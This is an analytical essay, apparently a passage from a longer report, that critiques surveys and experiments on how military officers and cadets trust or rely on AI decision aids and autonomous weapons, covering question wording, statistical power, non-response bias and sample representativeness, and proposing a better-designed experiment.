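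The cadets said how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". The questionnaire described potentially lethal robots at four levels of autonomy. The last two figures below are estimates from the published results.

| What the robot can do | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy |
|---|---|
| Nothing without a human operator, who controls every function | 3% |
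| Some preprogrammed functions, under human control | 6% |
| Decide how to use force in set areas, without direct human oversight | 32% |
| Set and complete its own tasks anywhere, without human input | 47% |

The cadets' unwillingness to deploy with the robot rose most when it could decide how to use force. Even then, 51.7% were willing or somewhat willing, and about 17% were unsure.

In Galliott and Wyatt's survey, 41.9% of Navy, 48.2% of Army and 50% of Air Force respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with weapons at the highest level of autonomy. No average of these figures can exceed 50%, and weighting them by the size of each service gives about 47%. Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a significant majority would be unwilling to deploy with fully autonomous weapons, but there is a majority only if it includes cadets who were unsure.

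The last step in the table also changes several things at once. *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes* (2021), Galliott and Wyatt's second article on the survey, gives the exact wording. The most autonomous robot could also imitate human-level decision-making, work in any environment and learn from its mistakes. A cadet might have objected to any of these, and a conjoint experiment would vary them separately.

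The cadets also rated how much various risks and benefits mattered to their views. Accurate targeting and identification were important to more than 86%, safety to 83%, the loss of human control to 75.5%, and accountability to only 59.4%. Between 83% and 89% considered it important to reduce harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians, while fewer than 12% considered reducing harm to enemy combatants important.

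Galliott and Wyatt treat the highest-rated items as the strongest influences on willingness to deploy. But cadets can rate an item as important even if it has little effect on their choices, and they did not have to choose between items. The war-college survey addressed this by varying precision and civilian casualties at random, and both affected officers' ratings. This makes the Australian finding more plausible, though the war-college officers were older and from another country.

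A later chapter by Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, uses data from an academy survey to argue that cadets are open to working with autonomous systems under the right conditions, whereas the 2020 article emphasises their reluctance. Both descriptions fit the table above, depending on the level of autonomy, so saying simply that Australian cadets accept or reject military robots is not a useful summary.

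### Officers and command software

Army officers are more likely to encounter AI in a headquarters than in an autonomous robot. In *Evolving towards military innovation*, Neads, Farrell and Galbreath (2023) found that Australian Army officers' attitudes to the future use of AI for command and control grew out of their shared experience of existing programmes to digitise the force.

An officer whose last command system crashed during exercises may give an AI system a low rating on a questionnaire because they expect it to crash too. That rating would then be evidence about the old software. Neads and colleagues' finding doesn't show how often officers accept a recommendation, because their study was meant to explain how professional debate shapes innovation.

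The Australian Army Research Centre has published work that is more directly relevant to AI advice. A research team used a choice experiment to determine the effect of AI-supported decision-making in battlefield settings, then immediately asked participants open-ended questions. Unlike the cadet questionnaire, such an experiment can estimate what affects people's choices, and the written answers can suggest why.

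Lushenko cites a 2017 study of how the South Korean army adopted an earlier kind of software, group decision-support systems, which help a staff share information and reach a decision together. The study examined what affected the systems' assimilation, or how fully they became part of the organisation's work. Assimilation doesn't show whether officers follow good advice and reject bad advice, because a staff can use a system every day and still overrule it often.

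### The British and Dutch studies

In their 2025 British study, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, Miron, Sattler and colleagues asked about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to raise a person's abilities above the normal level. But Lushenko, who uses the study to extend his results to the war room, describes it as a study of attitudes towards AI.

Miron and colleagues held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel online. Participants rated how important and appropriate nine ethical principles were for developing and using augmentation. The principles included necessity, informed consent, privacy and human dignity. Some of these would also matter for AI, but consenting to a change in one's own body is very different from deciding whether to trust a targeting system. The study therefore gives Lushenko's argument almost no support.

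In September 2025, David Whetham, a military ethicist at King's College London and one of Miron's co-authors, described another, more relevant British study to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group's record appears in *AI in Military and Defence* (2026). Whetham said that students on Britain's Advanced Command and Staff Course valued AI and saw its relevance to their work, but lacked the basic knowledge to use it well or ethically. He also warned of a gap between what staff officers think they know about AI and what they do know.

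Whetham did not name the study or give its sample size or questions, so this is a lead to follow up rather than a measured result. If the gap is real, it limits what opinion surveys can show, because officers with a vague idea of AI may be imagining quite different systems when they answer the same question.

The Dutch source, Verdiesen's 2017 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines moral values and perceptions of agency in autonomous weapons. Lushenko cites it as an example of research claiming that service members uncritically defer to machines. But people who see a weapon as an agent, something that acts for itself, do not necessarily follow its advice, and they might be more suspicious of a machine that seems to have intentions.

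### American national security practitioners

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 Americans for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They recruited people through professional networks and sent 350 invitations. Respondents answered between April and July 2026, so this is one of the few surveys carried out after the war with Iran began.

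Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed current and former civilian officials, military officers, academics and technical experts, among them retired generals. Their description of the sample does not give the number of serving officers. About 45 respondents had worked in the Department of Defense at some point, including civilians and people who have since left. Serving officers were therefore probably a small minority, so the percentages are not a reliable measure of officers' opinions.

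Some of the questions still bear on overriding AI. Respondents ranked as the top military risk that AI would speed up decisions beyond human command, and they named decision support among the largest opportunities. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked whether operators could notice that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. Nearly half (48%) said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible. These answers concern whether people could override a system, not whether they would choose to.

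The answers on banning certain uses of AI are harder to reconcile. Seventy per cent backed a ban on autonomous military action, but only 56% backed a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation. Taken literally, the first ban includes the second, so anyone who supports the first should also support the second. Some respondents may have understood "military action" as starting a conflict, and "lethal autonomy" as including defences that must fire within seconds. Quoting only one of these figures would give a misleading impression of how much autonomy this group would accept.

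### From decision aid to weapon

A survey question changes even more when its subject is an autonomous weapon instead of a decision aid. The Finnish statement is about relying on an AI-made operational picture, while the Australian question is about deploying alongside a robot that decides how to use force, although both seem to measure whether an officer trusts AI.

An officer might believe that an AI system misidentifies 5 objects in every 100. If the system supplies a picture, the officer may expect to catch four of those errors before acting on them, leaving one. If the same software controls a weapon without oversight, all five errors can lead to an attack. The officer could therefore agree with the Finnish statement and refuse to deploy with the Australian robot while trusting the software equally.

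A cadet might also distrust a robot's judgment but agree to deploy with it because it would draw fire away from the platoon. Willingness to deploy depends on trust, but also on duty, danger and moral objections to letting a machine kill. These other factors affect answers to the Finnish statement less, but someone who would use the picture after a colleague had checked it might disagree with the statement because of the word "directly", even though checking is a sensible way to use an aid.

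Information about a weapon's benefits can change opinion considerably. Galliott and Wyatt cite a 2016 study by Horowitz in which the American public's opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons were described as protecting US soldiers and being more effective than remotely operated ones. A survey that mentions only that the weapon can kill on its own will find more opposition than one that also mentions the soldiers it protects, and neither result can be treated as the true level of support.

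Small choices of wording can also affect the results. In the Australian question about blame, an autonomous system makes an error while operating in a predefined area, in accordance with the manufacturer's instructions. Cadets ranked who should be held responsible, from "most responsible" to "somewhat responsible". Following the instructions makes the user look less culpable, and even the lowest rank implies some responsibility. Cadets might have chosen a different order if the user had ignored a warning.

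Researchers could measure the effect of a question's wording by randomly assigning two versions of it. Half the officers on a Finnish course could rate the statement that AI should be limited to routine tasks, and the other half the statement that its use should extend beyond them. If some officers tend to agree with whatever statement they read, the first group would look more cautious about AI and the second more enthusiastic.

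Describing what the user of a decision aid can check would also help. In their work on designing autonomous systems, Galliott and Wyatt list a way to see how confident a robot is in its decisions. A questionnaire could describe an operational picture with that feature to half of the officers and without it to the rest. This would test whether the feature changes their stated willingness to rely on the picture, but researchers would still need an advice task to see whether officers notice when the system is unsure.

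### Which countries can be compared

The surveys are most usefully compared by how opinions change within each one. Australian cadets became less willing to deploy as robots became more autonomous, and American war-college officers gave fully autonomous systems lower trust ratings than systems under shared control. The written answers from Finland are consistent with this. Together, the three surveys suggest a fairly robust preference for some human involvement among the officers and cadets who took part, although the American officers did not prefer complete human control.

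The levels of support are not comparable, because the Australian figure is the share of cadets who were reluctant to deploy with a fully autonomous robot (47%), while the war-college figure is officers' average trust rating (0.59). The cadets were also much younger and answered four years earlier. Even if both results were on the same scale, the effect of nationality could not be separated from the effects of age, rank, date and technology.

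Researchers could make a better comparison by asking officers on similar staff courses the same translated questions in the same month. Finnish and British staff-course students would be a good start, since many are at a similar stage of their careers. Researchers would need to check that terms such as "rely" and "operational picture" meant the same thing in both languages. They would also need to give both groups an advice task, to compare differences in opinion with differences in behaviour.

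Turunen and Keinonen note that there is little public research on officers' attitudes to military AI, and the studies so far cover a narrow range of countries, with a focus on Western forces. *Black Box Warfare*, an Israeli experiment, is an important exception. It found strong algorithm aversion, so it should not be assumed that officers everywhere are eager to follow machines. The nine-country experiment included Chinese city-dwellers, but their answers do not show what Chinese officers think.

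None of these studies sampled officers from China, India or Ukraine. Ukrainian officers would be especially informative, because many have used decision-support software in combat and have seen the results of its errors. Finnish officers, who have not fought Russia, cited it as a reason to adopt AI. Ukrainian officers might feel the same urgency, but they could also have learned in combat which of the software's recommendations to ignore.

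## What small, self-selected military samples can and cannot show

Many of the military experiments had fewer than 250 participants, nearly all of them volunteers from one or two schools. Samples like these can show that an experimental treatment changed the participants' answers. They are much weaker evidence of how much other officers trust or rely on AI decision aids.

Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in answers to the version of the survey that officers read, but it does not make the participants typical of other officers. For that, researchers would need to select participants at random from a list of all officers and get answers from nearly everyone selected. Few if any of the military studies came close to doing this.

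Suppose a notice about an AI aid's weak points makes technically trained officers 20 percentage points more likely to catch its errors and has no effect on other officers. If 80% of an experiment's volunteers have technical training, a well-run experiment will find an effect of 16 points. If only 30% of all officers have that training, the effect across the officer corps is 6 points. The experiment's estimate would be accurate for its volunteers but nearly three times too large for the corps.

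### Why so few officers take part

Outside researchers can't survey an army's colonels without permission. In the United States, the Department of Defense instruction *DoD Surveys* (2015) requires central review of any survey that covers more than one service or that an outsider requests. Reviewers check that existing data would not answer the question, that the survey is the least burdensome way to get valid answers, and that it protects respondents' identities. They have 15 working days for a first review and may ask for more time. Research on human subjects also needs separate clearance from an ethics board or a human-protection official. The department's Office of People Analytics still lists the instruction as current.

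A service that surveys only its own people is exempt from that instruction, but it usually has its own rules. The U.S. Navy reviews all its surveys to ensure they don't interfere with operations, waste sailors' time or repeat earlier work. Air University's *Survey Control* specifies which survey software researchers at the Air Force's main group of schools must use. At West Point, the United States Military Academy's *Human Research Protections Program (HRPP)* (2025) has a chapter on cadets as research subjects, with sections on extra credit, class time and undue influence. The academy's joint ethics board disbanded in December 2023, so researchers there now rely on other institutions' boards for any study that needs full ethical review.

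These protections are sensible for people who are used to obeying requests from superiors. They also favour insiders who study one school at a time. Lushenko teaches at the Army War College, and Samotin, one of the cadet study's three researchers, works at West Point.

A war college has only a few hundred students a year, so even an insider with a perfect response rate would get a modest sample. Senior people are also busy and cautious. *Elite Experiments* (2021), an article on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva, reports that elites were more likely to take part if they were assured of anonymity and ethical approval and understood what they would gain.

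### What 100 officers can detect

A study's statistical power is the probability that it will find an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. For two groups of n people each, the smallest difference that meets this standard, in standard deviations of the answers, is roughly:

smallest reliable difference = 2.8 × √(2 / n)

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the 5% significance level if the true difference is about 2.8 times its standard error. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. With 100 officers in five groups of 20, the difference between two groups would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations.

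| Officers per group | Total in five groups | Smallest reliable difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 250 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.28 |

On a five-point trust scale with a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 0.9 points is as large as if nearly every officer had moved from "neutral" to "trust". Changes in the wording of a scenario rarely have so large an effect. If the true difference were 0.3 points, an experiment with 20 officers per group would detect it about 16% of the time.

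Lushenko's four-scenario study may have had groups of about this size. The estimates given earlier for that study were 25, 78 and 124 officers per group, but with those numbers a true difference of the size he reported would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the groups would need to be about twice as large, at 50, 153 and 251 officers. Comparing both strategic scenarios with both tactical ones would help a little, because each side would have about 40 officers and the smallest difference the study could reliably detect would fall to 0.63 standard deviations. But that comparison would show only the effect of the level of decision, averaged over human and machine oversight.

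Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. With 20 officers per group, an observed difference must be at least 0.62 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true difference is 0.3, any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least twice the true size. A reader who sees only the significant findings of small studies will therefore overestimate how strongly officers respond to AI.

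Low statistical power is common outside military research too. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz 2022) cites a meta-analysis that put the average power of political science studies at only 11%. A study with that power would miss a real effect about nine times in ten.

### Nine ratings from each officer

Lushenko's survey on described systems partly addressed this problem by asking each officer to rate nine profiles. He says the resulting 800 or more ratings gave the study strong statistical power. It had strong power for estimates of individual features, but not for comparisons between types of officers.

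Each officer rated about three profiles with maximum precision and three with moderate precision, so the two kinds of profile can be compared using the same officer's ratings. A generally suspicious officer gives low marks to both, so the suspicion largely cancels out in the comparison. In an experiment with one rating per officer, that suspicion would add noise to the results for whichever group the officer was in.

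Suppose a single rating has random noise of 1 point on the five-point scale. The difference between the averages of an officer's two sets of three ratings then has noise of √(1/3 + 1/3), or 0.82 points. Averaging over 100 officers divides this by 10 and gives a standard error of 0.08. With only one rating from each officer, the standard error would be about three times as large.

Officers also differ in how much they care about precision. If that varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error becomes:

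√(0.5² + 0.82²) / √100 = 0.096

Giving each officer 18 profiles would lower it to 0.076, but getting it below 0.05 would require more than 100 officers, however many profiles each was given. This is why Lushenko clustered his standard errors by respondent, which accounts for the similarity among one person's answers.

The extra ratings help much less with the average level of trust. The usual adjustment divides the number of ratings by:

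1 + (ratings per officer − 1) × correlation between one officer's ratings

If 100 officers each give nine ratings, and the correlation between ratings from the same officer is 0.3, the total of 900 is divided by 3.4, so the ratings carry about as much information as 265 independent ones. If each officer gave the same rating every time, the correlation would be 1 and the 900 ratings would carry only as much information as 100 independent ones.

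The small sample also limits comparisons between officers. Lushenko found that officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI gave higher ratings, but each officer has only one view on congressional approval, so the result depends on about 100 people. Combinations of features also received few ratings. For example, only one profile in 12 described a fully autonomous system used for strikes, which gives about 70 ratings, or fewer than one per officer.

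### Twenty estimates and a loose threshold

Lushenko counts a result as statistically significant if p is below .10, and he estimates some twenty effects for the nine features. If none of those features mattered, he should still expect two significant results (20 × 0.10). The chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

At the more common threshold of .05, he should expect one false positive, and the chance of at least one would be 64%. These percentages are roughly right, although they assume independent estimates and his estimates for the same feature share a baseline.

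Running 20 significance tests casts far more doubt on some of the study's findings than on others. A strict remedy is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0025. The effects of civilian casualties, maximum precision and full autonomy all meet this threshold, with p below .001. The effects of intelligence collection and of a high contribution to the mission are significant only at .05, and the extra trust in systems used for protection rather than strikes only at .10. These weaker results may well be real, but they need a second study before anyone bases policy on them.

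Registering the study in advance stopped Lushenko from choosing his hypotheses after seeing the data, but it did not reduce the number of tests. The result on congressional approval warrants more caution because it was not one of the nine hypotheses. He describes it as the only additional finding when he looked at which other characteristics might affect trust. If he had checked five of them at the .10 level, the chance of at least one false positive would have been 41%.

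### The officers who did not answer

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it does not correct for the people who decline to take part. The error they cause in an average or a percentage is:

bias = share who did not answer × (answerers' result − non-answerers' result)

West Point's response rate was 44.6%, so 55.4% of the cadets did not complete the survey. If 60% of those who answered held a particular opinion, but only 50% of the others did, the true figure for the course would be 54.5%, and the survey would overstate it by about 5.5 points (0.554 × 10). Inviting ten times as many cadets would not reduce this error if the response rate and the gap between the two groups stayed the same.

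| Survey | Invited | Answered | Bias from a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish staff officers | About 194 | 134 (69%) | 3.1 points |
| West Point cadets | 529 | 236 (45%) | 5.5 points |
| American security practitioners | 350 | 111 (32%) | 6.8 points |

The 10-point gap is hypothetical, because nobody knows how the people who didn't take the survey would have answered. Lushenko gives no response rate for the war colleges, and Macdonald and Schneider let air controllers recruit one another, which left no list of people who declined. The formula therefore can't be applied to either survey.

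The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate how different the missing people would have to be to overturn a result. By the adjusted estimates of Kahn and colleagues, cadets followed 8.3% of an algorithm's wrong recommendations, compared with 18.2% for civilians. For the whole course to match the civilians, the 293 cadets who did not complete the survey would have to have followed about 26%, more than three times their classmates' rate. That is hard to believe, so non-response may have exaggerated the difference between cadets and civilians but is unlikely to have created it.

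The formula applies to experimental effects as well as to opinions. If an algorithm's description affects volunteers 10 points more than it would affect the others, a study with a 44.6% response rate will overstate the average effect for the whole course by 5.5 points. Random assignment does not prevent this, because it happens after people have decided to take part.

Written comments come from an even narrower group. About 68% of the Finnish respondents explained their answers, some 91 officers and fewer than half of those invited. People with strong views are more likely to write them down, so the comments are a good guide to the range of arguments but not to how common each one is.

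### All of a course or all officers

Turunen and Keinonen describe their 134 respondents as representative of the target group. The precision of their percentages depends on what that group is.

The usual margin of error for a percentage near 50 in a sample of 134 is 8.5 points in either direction. That formula assumes a very large population. The Finnish courses had only about 194 students, so just 60 were missing. The finite-population correction allows for this by multiplying the margin of error by:

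√((194 − 134) / (194 − 1)) = 0.56

The margin shrinks to 4.7 points. If all 194 students had answered, the correction would reduce the margin to zero, because every student's answer would be known.

The smaller margin, 4.7 points, applies only to the students on those courses. For estimates of what next year's students will think, or what Finnish officers think in general, the margin is at least the full 8.5 points. Even that is too optimistic, because the armed forces select people for the General Staff Officer Course rather than drawing them at random. The correction also assumes that the 60 missing students resemble the others. A 10-point gap between the two groups would add a bias of 3.1 points, about two-thirds of the 4.7-point margin.

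The same distinction matters for the apparent change in Finnish opinion by 2025. The earlier estimate that chance could produce a difference of up to 17 points applies if both groups are samples of officers in general. For a comparison of only these particular courses, the figure falls to about 9.5 points. A difference of 12 points would then be good evidence that the two sets of students had different views, but not that opinion had changed in the officer corps.

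### Who volunteers and what they feel able to say

Officers who volunteer for a survey on AI probably find the subject more interesting than those who decline. They may be enthusiasts or critics, so it isn't clear which way their answers will lean. Even if every student at a war college responded, they would differ from their peers, because the services chose them for promotion potential. Officers with the most recent experience of AI aids are often the hardest to survey, because they are in a headquarters or on a ship rather than at school.

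Rank and institution can also shape what people say. Lushenko expects the wish to give acceptable answers to be powerful in the military, where leaders set the norms that subordinates follow. He surveyed students at the college where he teaches. The course director invited the West Point cadets, and the Finnish officers answered through Moodle, a coursework platform. A student may be reluctant to tell a teaching institution that a technology its leaders favour is useless, even in a survey that removes names, though this doesn't mean that anyone was dishonest.

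If all respondents inflate their ratings by the same amount, comparisons between randomly assigned scenarios are still sound because the inflation cancels out. It does not cancel out when the acceptable answer depends on the feature being varied. US policy calls for human judgment over the use of force, and officers learn this in training. When they rate fully autonomous systems lower, they may be reporting their own distrust, repeating the policy, or both. Lushenko argues that conjoint surveys reduce the pressure to give the acceptable answer. They probably do, because nine features change at once and each is less conspicuous, but officers can still easily notice human control.

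Researchers could measure the pressure by sending half of the invitations from the school and half from an outside university. If the officers invited by the school expressed more support for AI, institutional loyalty would be a likely reason, though the sender might also affect who replied. An advice task is less exposed to this pressure because the aircraft is either friendly or hostile, and there is no official view on which it is.

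### Whether the public can stand in for officers

The shortage of officers would matter less if civilians responded to experiments as officers do. In a 2022 meta-analysis, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected studies that had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The two groups differed significantly in 39 of the 162 effects he compared (24%). So many tests would produce some significant differences by chance. After he applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among them, 19 (12%) remained.

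Kertzer also compared elite and public opinion on foreign policy. Elites are on average older, more educated and more often male than the public. After he adjusted for such characteristics, the correlation between the two groups' opinions ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, depending on the year. On this view, much of the apparent effect of being in the elite comes from demographic differences.

Guntermann and Lenz checked the analysis and found that its results held under many changes of method, but they raised a serious doubt about what it means. Only 28 of the treatments had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 on the elites. Two groups that both ignore a treatment will look alike even if they differ in other ways. The two groups differed in 43% of the cases where the treatment affected the public, and in 63% of those where it affected the elites.

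The 63% is probably too high. Because elite samples are small, an effect has to look large in them to be significant. Picking out the significant effects therefore selects cases in which chance exaggerated the elites' response, and with it the gap between elites and the public. Small samples also make real differences between the two easy to miss. With 100 officers and 1,000 civilians, each split into two equal groups, the effect on officers would have to differ from the effect on civilians by about 0.6 standard deviations for the study to detect the difference reliably. The 12% is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how often elites differ from the public.

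More recent work supports Kertzer in at least one area. Curtis Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found that the three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 between the answers of elites and members of the public who had received no treatment.

These results concern political opinions and choices, which do not call for much technical skill. They are some evidence that a survey of the public can show which features of an AI system officers will like or dislike. They are much weaker evidence that it can predict who will catch an aid's mistakes. On aircraft recognition, the only task in this literature that both groups have taken, the West Point cadets were far better than civilians. The cadets also responded to the description of an adviser's testing,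 while civilians of similar age hardly did, so the groups differed in the effect of the treatment as well as in skill.

Civilians can still help explain what makes officers different. A researcher could train a random half of a civilian sample to recognise aircraft as well as cadets do, then give everyone the advice task. If the trained half behaved like cadets, skill would explain much of the gap between civilians and cadets.

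### Sixteen officers from LinkedIn

The smallest military sample in this field comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Its *How AI Will Transform the Army Workforce* estimates how much of the work of 131 Army officer specialties existing AI tools could affect. It does not measure trust or reliance. The researchers matched each specialty to its closest civilian occupation in a Department of Labor database. Their estimates ranged from 25% for infantry officers to 64% for family doctors.

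Infantry and artillery officers have no close civilian counterpart, so the researchers also recruited some through LinkedIn and surveyed them. Eleven infantry officers and five artillery officers answered about peacetime tasks, and eight infantry officers and two artillery officers answered about wartime tasks. From these answers, SCSP reports that AI could affect more of an officer's work in war than in peace, with the share rising from 25% to 33% for infantry and from 33% to 40% for artillery.

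One person is 20% of a sample of five and half of a sample of two. With two answers, the standard 95% confidence interval extends nine standard deviations on either side of the average, which on most scales includes every possible answer. With eight answers, it extends about 0.8 standard deviations. The wartime figure for infantry is therefore very rough, and the one for artillery provides almost no information about artillery officers in general.

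Officers recruited through LinkedIn may be planning a civilian career or may spend more time at a desk, and either could affect how they describe their tasks. Researchers also cannot calculate a response rate without knowing how many officers saw the request.

The survey is still of some use. The infantry officers' average score for the importance of identifying objects and events rose from 1.88 in peacetime to 6.35 in war, and it makes sense that this would matter more in combat. SCSP calls the results "a promising hypothesis, not a definitive conclusion", which is about right. It would be a mistake to quote the 40% for artillery without mentioning the two officers behind it.

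### What more respondents would not fix

Testing 10,000 officers on the aircraft task would measure their behavior in that task very precisely, but it would not show how they behave when a mistake kills someone. The cadets received the same bonus points however many aircraft they got wrong. Real danger might make officers check more carefully or make them more willing to let the software decide, and the existing experiments don't show which is more common. Researchers can't reproduce the danger, but they could at least penalize errors, and penalize some more than others. For example, they could deduct five points for shooting at a friendly aircraft and one point for missing a hostile one, then see whether officers became more reluctant to accept the identification "hostile".

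Participants also decide alone, whereas an officer on duty has a staff, a commander and standing orders. Suppose three people review each recommendation, and each would miss one error in ten. One error in a thousand gets past all three if they check independently, but one in ten does if the second and third don't check because they assume the first has. An experiment on individuals can't distinguish these cases. Kahn and colleagues suggest team-based laboratory experiments to study the effects of procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants.

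Participants in these experiments also use the aid only briefly and mostly don't learn how its advice turned out. In the aircraft task, they saw at most ten recommendations and never found out which were right. An officer who uses an aid for months learns when it tends to fail, or stops looking for failures because they are so rare. If an aid is wrong once in 100 times, an officer has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in the first 100 recommendations. People may be most careless with an aid this reliable, but a task in which half the advice is wrong can't show whether they are.

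To observe 100 wrong recommendations from an aid that is wrong 1% of the time, researchers would need 10,000 rounds, or 100 rounds from each of 100 officers. More frequent errors would shorten the experiment, but officers would soon learn to distrust the aid. Researchers can instead have the aid make no errors for many rounds and then introduce a few. This tests whether officers are still checking its recommendations, though each officer can be surprised only once or twice.

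The aid's output is also changing. When an aid classifies an aircraft as friendly or hostile, the participant either switches their answer or doesn't. A language model that proposes a course of action gives several paragraphs of reasons, and an officer can accept the plan, reject it, ask questions or change one part. The switching rate doesn't capture partial acceptance, such as keeping 90% of a plan and correcting the rest, even though that may be the best response.

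The aircraft task also has participants commit to an answer before they see the advice, which gives them something to defend. An officer who asks a model for a plan, by contrast, usually reads it before forming a view. Reading the plan first could make good alternatives harder to think of, and so lead officers to rely on the model more than the aircraft task suggests. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of officers to sketch their own plan first.

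To score the result, researchers could plant a specific flaw in some of the plans, such as a route over a bridge that can't carry the vehicles. They would then record how many officers found the flaw, how many rejected sound plans, and whether a more persuasive explanation made the flaw harder to spot. Participants would need to know how to plan an operation, so civilians could not take the officers' place.

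### A better experiment

A stronger study would sample several schools, such as a service academy, a staff college, a war college and a school for senior sergeants. The researchers would draw names at random from each school's roll and record the rank, age and branch of everyone they invited. They would then pick a random quarter of the people who did not reply and try much harder to reach them, by telephone or in person. Those answers would help estimate how people who did not reply differ from those who did, which researchers have had to guess in the existing studies.

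Each officer would judge 40 aircraft and receive advice from an aid of known accuracy. If the aid is right 30 times, and an officer working alone is right 70% of the time, the officer and the aid should disagree on about 16 aircraft.

| | Officer's first answer right | Officer's first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (30 rounds) | 21, no disagreement | 9 chances to accept good advice |
| Aid wrong (10 rounds) | 7 chances to reject bad advice | 3, no disagreement |

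The main results would be the share of good advice that officers accepted and the share of bad advice that they rejected, counting only cases where the aid contradicted them. Using these two measures avoids the weaknesses of a plain switching rate. The researchers would name them in advance, which leaves less room for chance findings.

A random half of the officers would work with an aid that is right 75% of the time, and the rest with one that is right 60% of the time. All of them would learn the right answer after every round. An officer who is right 70% of the time does better by following the first aid when they disagree with it and by overruling the second. If officers came to rely more on the better aid as the rounds went on, their behaviour would be direct evidence of calibrated trust. A few trust questions before and after would show whether their attitudes changed with their behaviour.

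The researchers would also randomly assign half of the officers in each school to a short course on the aid, with practice at spotting its typical errors. The others would spend the same time on an unrelated subject and take the course after the test. This would separate the effect of training from that of selection.

About 125 officers could be enough to test whether a course makes officers less likely to accept bad AI advice. Suppose that officers who haven't taken the course accept 20% of the bad advice that contradicts their own judgment, and that the course cuts this to 10%. With seven such rounds per officer and a correlation of 0.2 between one officer's answers, about 62 officers in each group would give 80% power. Detecting a cut from 20% to 15% would take about 570 officers in total. Detecting a 10-point difference in the course's effect between two halves of the sample, such as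 younger and older officers, would take about 500.

Several schools together could supply that many officers, although a survey across services would have to go through the Pentagon's central review. The researchers could then give the same officers the task again six months later, with new aircraft, to see how much of the training had lasted.
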